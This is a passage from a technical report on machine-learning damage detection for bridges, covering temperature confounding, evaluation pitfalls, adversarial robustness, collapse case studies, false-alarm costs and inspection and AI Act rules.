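Most deterioration takes years, unlike deliberate damage, which takes days. The Westend Bridge, which carries Berlin's A100 motorway, has one of the longest continuous monitoring records. In 1990, workers accidentally cut three of its tendons. After repairs, Germany's Federal Institute for Materials Research and Testing installed a monitoring system. Hu, Tang and colleagues analysed its data from 2000 to 2013 and found that the bridge's frequencies varied by 7.4% to 17.5% within a year.

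They used the first year as a healthy baseline and fitted a curve that predicts each of five frequencies from five temperature sensors. For every later record, they computed

NI = ‖y − f(T)‖

where y is the list of measured frequencies, f(T) is the list predicted from the temperatures, and NI is a novelty index. A value more than three standard deviations above the baseline average counted as an outlier. The share of outliers was 1.37% soon after the baseline year. It had reached 8.66% by 2006/07 and jumped to 22.28% the following year.

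Hu, Tang and colleagues suggest that the tendons were losing tension. A strain gauge on one tendon supports this, since its yearly average fell from 85 to −44 millionths over the period. But the jump in outliers came around a long break in the record, when construction of a neighbouring bridge cut off the power. The construction could have changed the ground or the supports. The steady decline in the strain readings could also have come from the gauge drifting with age.

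A temperature sensor in the asphalt also failed for many months, so the researchers repeated the analysis with four sensors and found a similar trend. However, according to their description, they left out a different sensor from the one that had failed.

Their method also gives no answer in unusual weather. Temperatures in the baseline year ranged from −5.3 °C to 44.4 °C, and they discarded later records outside that range. This is better than guessing, but it leaves the bridge without a detector in hard frost. On the KW51 railway bridge, *Higher-Order Multivariate Environmental Influences in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) found that the relationships between frequencies also change with the combination of temperature and humidity. Hot, humid weather is rare in Belgium, so even a baseline longer than a year may contain few examples of it.

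Temperature affects some features less than others. *Investigating the influence of damage and frost on the strain mode shapes* describes a steel railway bridge with 80 fibre-optic strain sensors. Temperature can affect the bridge's frequencies enough to hide even severe damage, but the pattern of strain along the bridge can be almost insensitive to temperature. An owner could therefore avoid part of the problem by measuring strain patterns instead of frequencies, although this would require many more sensors.

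### Why random splits make a detector look better

Many laboratory accuracy figures come from a random split, in which researchers cut long recordings into short records, shuffle them, train on most and test on the rest. The Z24 damage tests produced recordings of 10.9 minutes at 100 readings a second, and each yields 31 records of 2,048 readings. If 70% of these go into training at random, a test record has about a 91% chance of having at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. That neighbour was recorded in nearly the same temperature, wind and traffic, with the sensors in the same places, so a network can score well by recognising the recording rather than the damage.

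Damage tests make this worse because each damaged state usually exists only briefly. Suppose researchers record a healthy bridge on a night at 9 °C and a damaged one on a night at 4 °C. If the records are split randomly into training and test sets, a network that responds only to temperature could label every test record correctly. On the next cold night, it would classify a healthy bridge as damaged.

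A detector can also recognize a damage step from a broken sensor rather than from the damage. According to *Unsupervised Learning-Based Anomaly Detection for Bridge Structural Health Monitoring*, some of the Z24's 16 accelerometers failed while in use. If one fails between two damage steps, its dead signal perfectly distinguishes the later step from the earlier one. *Zero-Shot Transfer Learning for Structural Health Monitoring using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) removed faulty channels from the Z24 data so that its network would have to identify damage from the vibration itself.

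Damage and time of year can be confused even in an analysis without a trained network. Gowdridge and colleagues treated each set of four Z24 frequencies as a point in four-dimensional space and compared the shapes of the resulting clouds. The damage cloud ranked as the most unusual, ahead of the one for freezing weather. But it holds only 457 records, all from the end of the campaign, so it covers a narrower range of weather than a full year. The ranking also depends on dividing each score by the number of records, without which the damage cloud ranks third of four. Gowdridge and colleagues checked the division by splitting the warm records in half, which gave nearly the same score as the full set, but this doesn't remove the difference in weather.

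A fairer test doesn't split any recording between the training and test data. The claim being tested determines what else researchers have to hold back from training. They have to hold back a whole winter to estimate how a detector would perform next winter, or a whole bridge to estimate how it would perform on a new one. If a damaged state was recorded on only one night, no split of that bridge's data can separate the effects of the damage from those of the conditions that night.

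### From one structure, or a simulation, to another

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Cross-Bridge Damage Diagnosis from Vibration Sensor Signals*, tested how well a network transfers between the Z24 and an aluminium model bridge about 3 m long. They trained it on unlabelled records from one healthy bridge, then adjusted it with a few labelled records from the other. With five labelled records per class, the average F1 score was 0.913 on the model bridge and 0.892 on the Z24.

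A network trained from scratch on the same five records per class scored about 0.54 on the model bridge, 37.1 points lower, so healthy data from a very different bridge helped a great deal. Transfer was hardest between the three-span Z24 and a two-span version of the model.

Five records of 20.48 seconds are less than two minutes of vibration per class, but the owner of an undamaged bridge has no records of damage at all. The smallest number of labelled records in the experiment was one per class, so the scores don't show how the detector would perform on a bridge with no damage data. Hu, He and colleagues used records that don't overlap, which stops the same readings from appearing in both training and test sets, but the labelled and test records for a damaged state may still come from the same night.

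The meaning of "damage" also changed between the bridges. On the model bridge it included added weights and seized bearings, but on a real bridge traffic adds weight every day and frost can seize a bearing until the thaw. A detector that had learned these changes as damage might describe the bridge's behaviour correctly and still raise a false alarm.

Simulation can supply the missing damage records, but the network may learn to recognise simulated data instead of damage. *Damage identification for bridges using machine learning* (2024) generated damaged states of KW51 with a computer model. For one training set, it labelled 39 measured sets of frequencies and one simulated set as intact. The measured frequencies contained environmental noise averaging 3%, with a maximum error of 6.7%. Unless the simulated damage records contain similar noise, a network could tell "intact" from "damaged"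 by distinguishing measurements from simulations. A test on data prepared the same way would not reveal the mistake.

Daskalakis, Panagiotopoulos and Tsogka (2022), in *Stretching Method-Based Damage Detection Using Neural Networks*, avoided that mismatch by simulating all their data: 10,000 healthy and 10,000 damaged examples of a 5 m beam at temperatures from −15 °C to 45 °C. When the damaged part lost less than about 40% of its stiffness, a person looking at a graph of the first frequency could not distinguish damage from temperature changes. The second frequency showed no jump at any level of damage because the damage was close to a point that hardly moves in that mode.

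In this simulation, temperature affects only the stiffness of the beam's material, according to one fixed formula. The beam has no asphalt, frozen bearings or ageing sensors. Daskalakis and colleagues assembled each simulated day from randomly chosen short segments. If the training and test examples drew on the same pool of segments, the test was even easier.

### Cracks, stains and shadows

In a photograph, a crack usually looks like a thin dark line, but so do construction joints, shadow edges, cables and streaks of dirty water. A network trained mostly on clean, evenly lit concrete has few examples from which to learn the difference, and may report a joint as a crack when used on a bridge.

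Stains can also cause missed damage. Water seeping through a crack often leaves a stain, so a network might learn to detect the stain rather than the crack. It would then find old, wet cracks but miss many new, dry ones. Testing it on photographs similar to the training photographs would not reveal this, because cracks and stains appear together in both sets.

The drone study of seven bridges separated training and test images by stretch of bridge, which is an easier test than using a new bridge with different concrete, dirt and light. A low error rate within one collection, such as the 4% on SDNET2018, also does not show how well a detector would work on a new bridge. An owner would need error rates on bridges absent from training, with joints, stains and shadows counted separately. A detector that fails on nearly every joint could still have a low average error rate if few of the images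 contain joints.

### What monitoring systems in use do

Very few learned damage detectors are in use on real structures, and Laflamme and colleagues think the lack of labelled data is probably the most important obstacle. Researchers have also developed and tested methods on components and small models, and these methods don't scale well. Most structures differ too much for a detector to move easily between them. Owners need results they can interpret and act on, but they can't tell from a novelty score what to repair. Nobody has yet assessed the risks of adoption systematically.

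Aviation has had a similar experience. The US Air Force became interested in built-in damage sensors in the 1980s, but according to Laflamme and colleagues that interest collapsed within the decade, partly because of extensive false calls. A later algorithm measured fatigue cracks around bolt holes, but didn't handle outliers robustly. It combined expert rules with more than 3 million simulations and 4,000 test samples, and no bridge owner has close to 4,000 samples of damage.

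Recent installations mostly give people better measurements. *Keeping watch on a one-of-a-kind bridge* (UW Department of Civil & Environmental Engineering, 2026) describes a University of Washington system on a floating Seattle bridge that began carrying light rail in March 2026. Sensors in the pontoons feed a digital twin, a computer model that also takes in weather data, satellite positions and the tension in the anchor cables. The bridge keeper set up alerts for high winds and other changes, so crews may no longer have to go out in a storm to check the waves. Here, a person chooses what triggers an alert and decides how to respond.

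In Germany, Fraunhofer's *Efficient Bridge Monitoring* (2026) presents a system based on acoustic emission, the sound that a material gives off when a crack grows or a wire snaps. Fraunhofer's *Reliable Bridge Monitoring* (2026) announces four more sensor systems for detecting damage early. Listening for snapping wires could help detect damage like the Z24 bridge's broken tendons, which hardly changed the bridge's natural frequencies. But the sensors have to be working when the wire breaks, because the sound doesn't repeat.

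*Smart Bridges Will Solve Our Bridge Crisis*, by Mosaferchi, Tayler and Westcott, describes cases where monitoring influenced decisions more. The account comes from a company that sells such systems, and covers four lift bridges in New York State and 20 bridges in Manitoba, Canada. Engineers compare measured strains with those from a computer model of the bridge as built, then set a load rating. New York lifted load restrictions on the basis of these ratings. Manitoba had planned to rebuild all 20 bridges but kept them open, and eight years later only four needed rehabilitation or rebuilding.

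The company presents this as a success, and it may well be one. But the owner uses monitoring as a reason to keep a doubtful bridge in service, so an error that makes the bridge look healthy matters more than in a system that only supplements inspections. The first step also sorts bridges by natural frequency, treating a higher frequency as a sign of better performance. A bridge tested in frost would look stiffer than it is in summer unless the engineers corrected for temperature.

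None of these accounts describes a neural network that decides on its own whether a bridge is damaged. Someone trying to mislead the systems they do describe would falsify readings or a threshold, and would have little use for an adversarial example. Adversarial examples would become more useful if owners let a learned detector decide whether a structure is damaged, which is the goal of much of the research.

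### Does adversarial robustness help with natural change?

Training a detector to withstand the worst small changes does not guarantee that it will cope with ordinary weather, though some evidence suggests it may help. Yang and colleagues' defence also made their bridge model more accurate under fairly strong random noise. Image-recognition research has also found that adversarial training often helps with fine-grained disturbances such as noise and blur.

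The transfer experiment by Hu, He and colleagues gives indirect support. In the first stage of training, they altered the records to imitate sensor faults, such as noise and missing readings, and differences in operation, such as stronger vibration. Leaving out the simulated sensor faults lowered the score on the other bridge by 4.0 points, so learning to ignore small corruptions did help with a large natural difference. Leaving out the operational changes lowered it by 6.2 points. However, both kinds of change were random, unlike those an adversary would make.

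The main argument against the assumption is that seasonal variation is much larger than the attack. In the earlier example of a 2 Hz frequency, the attacker could shift it by 0.0035 Hz, while a seasonal variation of 14% amounts to 0.28 Hz, 80 times as much. Yang and colleagues' best defence already lost much of its protection when the attack grew from 0.003 to 0.005. Their structures were also in laboratories, so their results include no seasonal variation.

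Training with a budget as large as the seasonal change would not solve the problem. Let f be a healthy record, s the change that a season makes to it and d the smaller change that damage makes. Suppose that the detector M gives the same label to every record within the seasonal distance:

M(f + δ) = "healthy" whenever ‖δ‖ ≤ ‖s‖

Since ‖d‖ is less than ‖s‖, M(f + d) must also be "healthy", so the detector misses the damage. The budget allows changes in every direction, while temperature moves the frequencies along a fairly predictable path. A useful detector has to ignore movement along that path and still respond to a smaller movement away from it. Subtracting the predicted effect of temperature does this, as on the Westend Bridge, but adversarial training with an ordinary budget does not.

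Raw vibration records can also change by far more than the largest perturbation allowed in any of the defence trials, even when the bridge has hardly changed. If a 2 Hz frequency changes by 1%, the new wave is half a cycle out of step with the old one after about 25 seconds, and some readings then differ by up to twice the wave's amplitude.

Adversarial training can make some natural changes harder to handle. Image-recognition networks trained this way have done worse on images with fog or altered contrast, which change the whole picture smoothly. Temperature also affects many measurements at once in a smooth way, so a damage detector might have similar trouble with it, but this is a guess based on image recognition. For now, adversarial training looks useful against sensor noise, but its benefit against seasonal changes is unproven.

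A detector that copes with the seasons isn't protected from attack either, and a temperature correction gives the attacker another target. At Useldange, where the frequency falls by about 0.7% per degree, a thermometer that reads 10 °C too warm would lower the predicted frequency by 7%. A real fall of 7%, nearly as large as any in the Z24 table, would then look like the effect of a warm day. A faulty thermometer could cause the same error by accident. Comparing the readings with those from a nearby weather station would expose an error this large, though perhaps not one of a degree or two.

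## What missed damage and false alarms cost

A weakened bridge may collapse if a faulty thermometer makes it look healthy. Frost can also make a sound bridge look damaged, and the owner may then pay for an inspection or close a road unnecessarily. Investigations of collapses and near misses give an idea of these consequences. In the cases that follow, inspectors were responsible for finding the damage, not learned detectors, but the findings also suggest what a detector would have had to measure.

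### A visible crack in Memphis

The Hernando de Soto Bridge carries Interstate 40 over the Mississippi. On 11 May 2021, inspectors found a crack through more than half the steel of a tie girder, the horizontal member that stops an arch from spreading. Santosuosso, McGormley and colleagues (2021), in *I-40 Hernando deSoto Bridge Fracture Investigation*, estimated that the bridge's own weight stressed the remaining steel to about 610 MPa, up from 280 MPa in the intact girder. Traffic pushed the stress closer to about 760 MPa, where the steel starts to stretch permanently.

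The fracture started from two cracks that formed during weld repairs, before the bridge opened in about 1973. An ultrasonic test in 1982 found a 25 mm flaw in the same joint but missed both cracks, which were about 170 mm and 200 mm long. The girder later broke in three sudden stages, and the crack was visible from outside after the second. A drone filmed it in May 2019, and a kayaker's photograph from 2016 also appears to show it. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, one inspector missed it in 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2020. A learned crack detector might have found it in the drone video, but it might also have reported many joints and shadows as cracks.

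The bridge also had 114 vibration sensors, which the University of Memphis installed in 2001 to study earthquakes. The system normally saved data only when an earthquake occurred, so the records available covered just a few days in some months of each year. After the closure, Pezeshk, Camp and colleagues (2021), in *Data Analyses from Seismic Instrumentation Installed on the I-40 Bridge*, compared the frequency content of 15-minute records taken at about the same time of year from 2016 to 2021. The similarity between years weakened in 2018, fell much further in 2019 and 2020, and recovered after the repair. They concluded that the crack began to affect the bridge in 2018, more than two years before the closure.

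The recovery after the repair makes sensor drift an unlikely explanation. But the date is hard to reconcile with the findings of Santosuosso and colleagues, who think the 2016 photograph probably shows the second break and place the third after the 2019 video. Pezeshk and colleagues also knew to look for a crack, picked the most typical records from each day and set no alarm threshold. The sensors probably recorded the damage, but nobody knows whether an automatic detector could have detected it without many false alarms.

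The repair cost $10 million, according to Tudor (2022) in *National Roadshow Series*. The closure cost the trucking industry alone an estimated $2.4 million a day, according to Equipment World's *Inspection Failure*, or about $200 million over the 83 days. Even a correct alarm can therefore be very expensive, although an earlier alarm might have allowed a planned repair and a shorter closure.

### Hidden damage in Dresden

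The section of Dresden's Carola Bridge that carried trams collapsed at 2:58 a.m. on 11 September 2024 (Marx, 2025, *Carolabrücke in Dresden*). A tram had just crossed, and nobody was hurt. *Die wechselvolle Geschichte der Carolabrücke in Dresden*, by the investigators Scheerer, Schacht and colleagues, attributes the collapse mainly to corrosion that cracked the steel tendons inside the concrete. In the deck above the pier where the bridge failed, more than two thirds of the tendons had at most 20% of their steel intact. Some wires had broken during construction, more than 50 years earlier.

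Dresden had inspected the bridge according to the accepted rules. A 1996 calculation indicated that the concrete would crack visibly before the bridge failed. When inspectors recorded fine cracks in 2000, engineers attributed them to creep, the slow deformation of concrete under load, because they already knew the bridge was sagging. They expected larger cracks if tendons were failing. But the dense reinforcement kept the cracks small, and a link to the neighbouring section helped hold up the damaged one.

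From 2004, engineers also measured the gap at a joint in the main span, but Scheerer and colleagues now consider that measurement unsuitable for giving warning. Measuring the deck's height at that joint would have been problematic too, because temperature could move the deck there by up to 65 mm in a day and a half, while a passing tram pushed it down by no more than 12 mm. A sensor on the link between the sections might have been more useful, because the link carried more load as the damaged section lost stiffness, but someone would first have had to realise how important the link was.

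After the collapse, the city installed acoustic sensors on the two sections still standing, and they detected more wires breaking in early 2025. *Slowly-Collapsing Bridge Disrupts River Navigation in Dresden*, a 2025 report by The Maritime Executive, describes how the city briefly halted shipping and then allowed it for only two hours a day. The monitoring led directly to action that protected people, but it started too late to record the earlier breaks.

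Temperature also contributed to the damage on both bridges. In Dresden, a sudden cold night after two hot weeks put extra stress on the tendons, and the resulting movement appears in the joint measurements. At Memphis, Santosuosso and colleagues found that an 11 °C drop added nearly 1,300 kN to the load in the uncracked tie girder, about a third of the maximum traffic load it was designed for. A detector that subtracts the expected effect of temperature could classify such a change as harmless, so engineers would need to check separately whether a weakened structure could bear the extra load.

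### Warnings that did not lead to action

On 28 January 2022, the Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh collapsed with a bus and four other vehicles on it, falling about 30 m into a park and seriously injuring two people. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collapse of the Fern Hollow Bridge, Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, January 28, 2022* (2024) reports that clogged drains had let water collect at the foot of a leg, where it corroded a steel plate until the plate failed. Inspection reports repeatedly recommended maintenance and repairs between 2005 and 2021, but the city failed to act on several of the recommendations.

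Contractors had also overestimated how much load the bridge could carry. The asphalt was nearly twice the thickness in their records, and they had not properly accounted for the lost steel or for how easily the legs could buckle. According to the NTSB, a correct calculation would have required the city to close the bridge.

A strain sensor close to the plate might have revealed the problem, but a detector based on the whole bridge's natural frequencies might have missed such local damage. A novelty detector installed in 2015 would have learned the corroded bridge as its healthy baseline. Even a correct alarm would have gone to an owner who already had years of warnings. The NTSB thinks it would have helped more if the contractors had identified the legs as parts whose failure could bring down the bridge, because the repairs would then probably have received the highest priority, with action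 due within seven days.

The clearest case for buildings is Champlain Towers South, the apartment block in Surfside, Florida, whose partial collapse in June 2021 killed 98 people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) examined about two dozen explanations and found that the collapse began at the pool deck, where the slab broke around the columns supporting it. NIST found that the first two connections failed in early and mid-June, but the surrounding slab held up the broken part for a time. ASIS International reports that cracks grew over about three weeks and the deck sagged further before it broke away from the building.

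Sensors measuring the deck's height might have recorded this sagging in time for an evacuation. Accelerometers in the tower might have shown very little until the end, because the damage began outside it. *Investigators point to pool deck as origin of Champlain Towers South collapse* (Bustos, 2025) notes that some signs of distress were visible in the weeks before the collapse, so people could have noticed them without sensors. NIST also found that the safety margins were too narrow from the start, so a novelty detector would have used an unsafe structure as its "healthy" baseline.

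### A fake photograph in Lancaster

False alarms rarely lead to an official investigation, but one in December 2025 disrupted a railway. After a magnitude 3.3 earthquake in north-west England, a photograph on social media appeared to show severe damage to Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the railway infrastructure, stopped trains for about an hour and a half while staff inspected the bridge and found no damage. The stoppage delayed 32 passenger and freight services, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge*.

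The photograph deceived people, not a damage detector. CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), a law firm's commentary published on 17 December, describes it as suspected to be AI-generated and notes that no formal investigation had begun. Stopping the trains was still reasonable, because the earthquake made damage more plausible and people could have died during a delay if the photograph had been genuine. Readings from sensors on the bridge might have shown sooner whether it was damaged, provided that staff had good reason to trust them.

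Neither the reports on Lancaster nor the investigations of the four structures record an attack on a learned damage detector in service. This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because few of these detectors are in use and an owner might mistake a successful attack for an ordinary error. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* is an entry in an incident monitor built from press articles, so an attack that nobody noticed or reported would not appear there.

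A precautionary closure can last much longer than the one in Lancaster. After the Carola collapse, Saxony checked similar bridges and found cracks near the tendons of one at Bad Schandau. The state closed it on 7 November 2024. After a load test, it reopened the bridge on 10 April 2025, but only to vehicles of up to 7.5 tonnes. *Elbebrücke Bad Schandau* (Sächsisches Staatsministerium für Infrastruktur und Landesentwicklung, 2025) reports that the steel and concrete were in better condition than feared, though the concrete had a long-term durability problem. The warning was partly right, but the region lost the crossing for five months while engineers assessed how serious the damage was.

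### Four hundred false alarms a year

The Los Alamos detector raised two false alarms on about 260 healthy test records, a rate of 0.8%. A monitoring system that takes a record every ten minutes produces 52,560 a year, so at the same rate a healthy bridge would trigger about 400 false alarms a year, or more than one a day. If each one stopped trains for an hour and a half, as in Lancaster, the line would be closed for a total of 25 days a year.

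The estimate is rough because it is based on only two errors. The 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.1% to 2.8%, or about 50 to 1,450 false alarms a year. Cutting false alarms to one a year would require a rate of about 0.002%. To show with 95% confidence that a detector had achieved this, engineers would need about 158,000 independent healthy records with no false alarms. That is three years of monitoring, and neighbouring records from the same bridge are not fully independent.

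Most alarms would be false even though the detector is accurate. Suppose that one record in 10,000 comes from a damaged structure and the detector catches 99% of the damage. Among a million records, 100 come from damaged structures, and 99 of those trigger an alarm. The other 999,900 records produce about 7,700 false alarms. The probability that an alarm is correct is therefore

99 / (99 + 7,700) ≈ 1.3%

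An engineer who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right almost 99% of the time.

Waiting for several alarms in a row helps if the errors are independent. Two consecutive false alarms would occur only about three times a year, and the detector would flag both of two consecutive damaged records 98% of the time. But false alarms often have a common cause, such as frost, that lasts for hours. If each false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another, about 200 pairs of consecutive false alarms would occur each year. Real damage also persists, so a day of almost continuous alarms is much stronger evidence than one alarm, unless the weather or a faulty sensor could explain the whole run.

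### When an alarm justifies an inspection or a closure

An alarm that is probably false can still be worth acting on. Let p be the probability that the structure is damaged, and L the average loss if the owner leaves the damage until the next scheduled inspection. Acting costs C and prevents a share e of that loss. Waiting then costs pL on average, and acting costs C + (1 − e)pL. Acting is cheaper when

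p > C / (eL)

For example, suppose a collapse would cost $500 million, including a value for the lives lost, and a damaged bridge has a 10% chance of collapsing before its next scheduled inspection. L is then $50 million. Suppose also that acting prevents 90% of the loss.

An extra inspection costing $20,000 is worthwhile if the probability of damage is above 0.044%. Closing the bridge for three days while inspectors examine it costs $7.2 million at the Memphis rate of $2.4 million a day, and is worthwhile only if that probability is above 16%. An alarm with a 1.3% chance of being correct justifies an inspection, but not a closure. On a quiet road where closing costs $20,000 a day, the threshold for closure is 0.13%, so the owner should close the bridge after a single such alarm.

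The owner's existing knowledge of a bridge matters just as much, so an owner should treat an alarm on a badly corroded bridge differently from one on a new bridge. Suppose a bridge has a long list of overdue repairs, as Fern Hollow did, and the probability of serious damage is one in 100 before the alarm. The same alarm raises that probability to about 57%, well above the threshold for closing even the busy bridge.

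Sending inspectors after each of 400 false alarms would cost $8 million a year. The calculation does not justify this, because an inspection that finds nothing lowers the probability of damage. The next alarm should then be treated as weaker evidence of damage, particularly if it occurs in the same weather. An owner with so many alarms would do better to group them and investigate the cause.

### What monitoring is worth

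Monitoring is worth money only if the results can change what the owner does. Its value is how much the detector lowers the average cost of the owner's best decision.

With the costs above and a one in 10,000 probability of damage, an owner without a detector does best by not ordering an extra inspection, at an average loss of $5,000. An owner with a detector inspects only after an alarm, which reduces the average cost to about $700, made up of $156 for inspections, $50 for damage the detector misses and $495 for losses that the inspection fails to prevent. The detector therefore saves an average of about $4,300 per decision, before the cost of buying and running the system.

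This value depends on the detector catching damage. The white-box attack on the Los Alamos detector hid 99.58% of the damage. If the owner kept following the rule during such an attack, almost all the benefit would disappear but the false alarms would remain. The reading would then be worth about −$135. An owner who knew about the attack could avoid that loss by ignoring the detector.

### When a "healthy" reading stops being reassuring

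The table shows how many of every million structures with a given kind of reading would be damaged, again assuming that one in 10,000 structures is damaged overall. The attack hides damage but does not alter records from healthy structures.

| Reading | No attack | Attack hiding 99.58% of damage |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 100 | 100 |
| "Damaged" | 12,700 | 55 |
| "Healthy" | 1 | 100 |

Without an attack, a "healthy" reading reduces the probability of damage a hundredfold. Under attack, the same reading leaves that probability almost unchanged, because damaged and sound structures are about as likely to produce it. The attacked detector raises an alarm on 0.42% of damaged records and 0.8% of healthy ones, so an alarm lowers the probability of damage.

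An owner usually can't know whether an attack is under way. Let a be the probability that someone is hiding the damage if the structure is damaged. The chance of a "healthy" reading from a damaged structure is then

0.01(1 − a) + 0.9958a

If a is 1%, about two in a million structures with a "healthy" reading are damaged, twice as many as without an attack. If a is 10%, about 11 in a million are. Improving the detector so that it catches 99.9% of damage instead of 99% would reduce that only to about 10. Once an attack is a realistic possibility, the owner gains more from making it harder than from improving accuracy on ordinary records.

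The danger is greatest if the owner cancels inspections because of "healthy" readings, since an attack can then leave the structure less safe than it was without a detector.

### Ignored alarms and misplaced trust

Frequent false alarms may also lead people to ignore correct ones or, as happened with the US Air Force's early damage sensors, to lose interest in the whole system. Someone who wanted to hide damage might therefore be able to do so without suppressing any alarms, by causing enough false ones that the staff raise the threshold or switch the detector off.

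At Fern Hollow, inspectors gave correct warnings, but the city failed to act on several of them. More accurate alarms would therefore not be enough if nobody had to respond. An owner could decide in advance who checks an alarm, how soon, and what evidence is enough to dismiss it. The seven-day deadline the NTSB describes for the highest-priority repairs is a model for such a rule.

Engineers in Dresden made the opposite mistake. They trusted a calculation that indicated the bridge would give visible warning, which made the small cracks seem less important. A detector that had reported "healthy" for years could likewise make a new crack seem less important to an engineer. These cases involve inspectors' warnings and an engineering calculation, so they don't establish how often staff would trust or ignore a learned detector.

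At Bad Schandau, the authorities now use monitoring to help keep a bridge with known defects open. The system includes fibre-optic sensors, and engineers evaluate its data every three months. The Sächsisches Staatsministerium für Infrastruktur und Landesentwicklung cites calculations that the bridge would remain safe for at least another year even if more tendons broke. This margin, which a bridge kept open on sensor readings alone would lack, gives engineers time to find an error in the monitoring, whether a fault or an attack caused it.

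## What inspection rules, standards and AI law ask for

The authorities at Bad Schandau decided how far to rely on monitoring after engineers had tested the bridge there. Inspection law limits that choice for bridges in general by setting out what a person must examine, and the European Union's AI Act may soon regulate some detectors directly. Neither sets a minimum accuracy under attack, so neither would have ruled out the Los Alamos detector on that basis.

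### Inspection by a person in the United States

The National Bridge Inspection Standards govern highway bridges on US public roads. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Inspection procedures* requires at least one qualified team leader to be at the bridge and take an active part throughout every routine inspection. A detector can't meet that requirement, however accurate, so monitoring can supplement a routine inspection but not replace it.

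The rules are stricter for steel members in tension whose failure could bring down part or all of a bridge. Inspectors have to examine these "hands-on", from within arm's length. The cracked tie girder at Memphis was such a member, and an inspector still missed the crack in four different years. A state can exempt a member by showing that the bridge has enough redundancy to survive its failure. The state has to submit written procedures based on a nationally recognised method, along with the bridge's baseline condition and criteria for reviewing the decision later. The Federal Highway Administration has to approve the procedures. The regulation has no similar exemption for members under continuous monitoring.

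Monitoring counts as a protective measure against scour, the loss of riverbed from around a bridge's foundations, so the owner of a bridge at risk may plan to monitor it instead of building physical protection, or do both. But a sensor can measure the depth of a riverbed directly, so this precedent gives little support for using a learned detector that has to infer damage from vibration.

The usual interval between routine inspections is 24 months. The rule in the Federal Register (2022) allows up to 48 months for bridges that meet certain criteria. An owner can extend the interval to 72 months with a risk assessment by a panel of experts, but must then add a simpler "service inspection" in between. The criteria concern features of the bridge, such as its condition and design, so installing a detector does not by itself qualify it for a longer interval. An owner could show monitoring data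 to the panel, which would have to decide for itself how much weight to give the data.

An alarm has no legal status of its own in these procedures. If engineers confirm a change that affects how much load the bridge can carry, they have three months to recalculate its load rating. The owner then has 30 days to post any new weight limit, and must close the bridge immediately if it can carry less than 3 tons of traffic. For bridges on the National Highway System, the authorities must also notify the Federal Highway Administration within 24 hours of a finding that warrants closure. The Code of Federal Regulations does not state whether an unconfirmed alarm counts as such a finding, which would matter to the owner of a detector that raises 400 false alarms a year.

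The same rules require someone other than the original inspector to review inspection reports and load calculations. They have no equivalent requirement for software, so an owner who uses a learned detector alongside inspections doesn't have to have anyone independent check its labels.

Engineers in the US already use AI in a supporting role. The American Society of Civil Engineers describes models that the engineering firm HDR trained on the national bridge inventory to forecast how bridges will deteriorate. HDR tested the models by holding back the latest five to ten years of data, and its engineers treat the forecasts as suggestions about which bridges deserve attention. The inventory depends on inspectors' ratings, so an owner who replaced inspections with such a model would gradually lose the data that keep the model accurate.

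### Germany and Italy

The 1999 edition of DIN 1076, Germany's standard for inspecting road structures, requires a main inspection every six years and a simpler one three years after each. In a main inspection, engineers examine every part of the structure at close range, using lifts or scaffolding where necessary. Between inspections, staff look over the structure every year and observe it during regular patrols. German road authorities have made DIN 1076 binding on themselves, although it is not a law.

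Sensors don't replace any of these inspections. But at Dresden, inspections that followed the accepted rules missed the broken tendons inside the concrete, which even an engineer at arm's length could not have seen. Hidden damage of this kind is a much stronger reason to add monitoring to inspections than to replace inspections with it.

Italy's 2020 guidelines for existing bridges give monitoring a larger role. Engineers place each bridge in one of five "classes of attention", from low to high, based on its condition, traffic and hazards such as earthquakes and landslides. For the highest class, the guidelines call for a detailed safety assessment and periodic or continuous monitoring, in addition to inspections. The owner of such a bridge may therefore have to install sensors, but the guidelines do not call for a test with deliberately altered data.

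### A duty for buildings

Florida has had a comparable duty for apartment buildings since 2022, the year after the Surfside collapse. Condominium and cooperative buildings with at least three habitable storeys need a "milestone inspection" when they are 30 years old, or 25 in some places, and every ten years after that. A licensed architect or engineer first examines the building visually. If they find signs of substantial structural deterioration, a more detailed second phase follows, in which the inspector may choose to test the structure.

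A damage detector could help in that second phase, but it can't replace the visual examination. It would be more useful between inspections. The cracks at Surfside grew over about three weeks, and an inspection done once every ten years has only about a 0.6% chance of falling within any given three weeks.

### Which structures the AI Act covers

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. These duties also bind suppliers outside the EU that sell a system there, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

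Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Its entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It does not include railways or buildings, so it would not cover a detector on the KW51 railway bridge or in an apartment block. The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, gives the broader example of "transport".

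AI systems can also be high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) mention rail systems as a possible case. But the Act applies only a few of its articles directly to rail products and leaves the rest to railway law, so a detector that qualified this way would not be directly subject to Article 15's robustness requirements. Wireless sensors are regulated products too. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, makes clear that a product doesn't become high-risk just because an outside body must check its use of radio spectrum.

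Under the draft guidelines, a detector on a road bridge counts as high-risk only if its user is a road authority or traffic-system operator that a member state has identified as a "critical entity" under a separate directive on resilience. The same software could therefore be high-risk on a national motorway bridge but unregulated on a town's bridge, even if the town's bridge is in worse condition. The supplier may not know which rules apply, because an owner doesn't have to disclose whether it is a critical entity. The European Commission suggests that an owner that doesn't disclose its status can write the high-risk requirements into the contract.

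It is also debatable whether "road traffic" covers the structural condition of a bridge. The essential services that the guidelines list for this sector are traffic control and intelligent transport systems, and neither includes maintaining the structure. However, one of the guidelines' examples of a high-risk system detects heavy objects on weak bridges, which suggests that the Commission does mean to include protection of the structure.

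### Whether a damage detector is a "safety component"

Under the 2026 amendment, a component is a safety component if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. On a plain reading, this includes a damage detector, because owners install detectors to find damage before someone gets hurt, and missed damage can leave people on an unsafe bridge.

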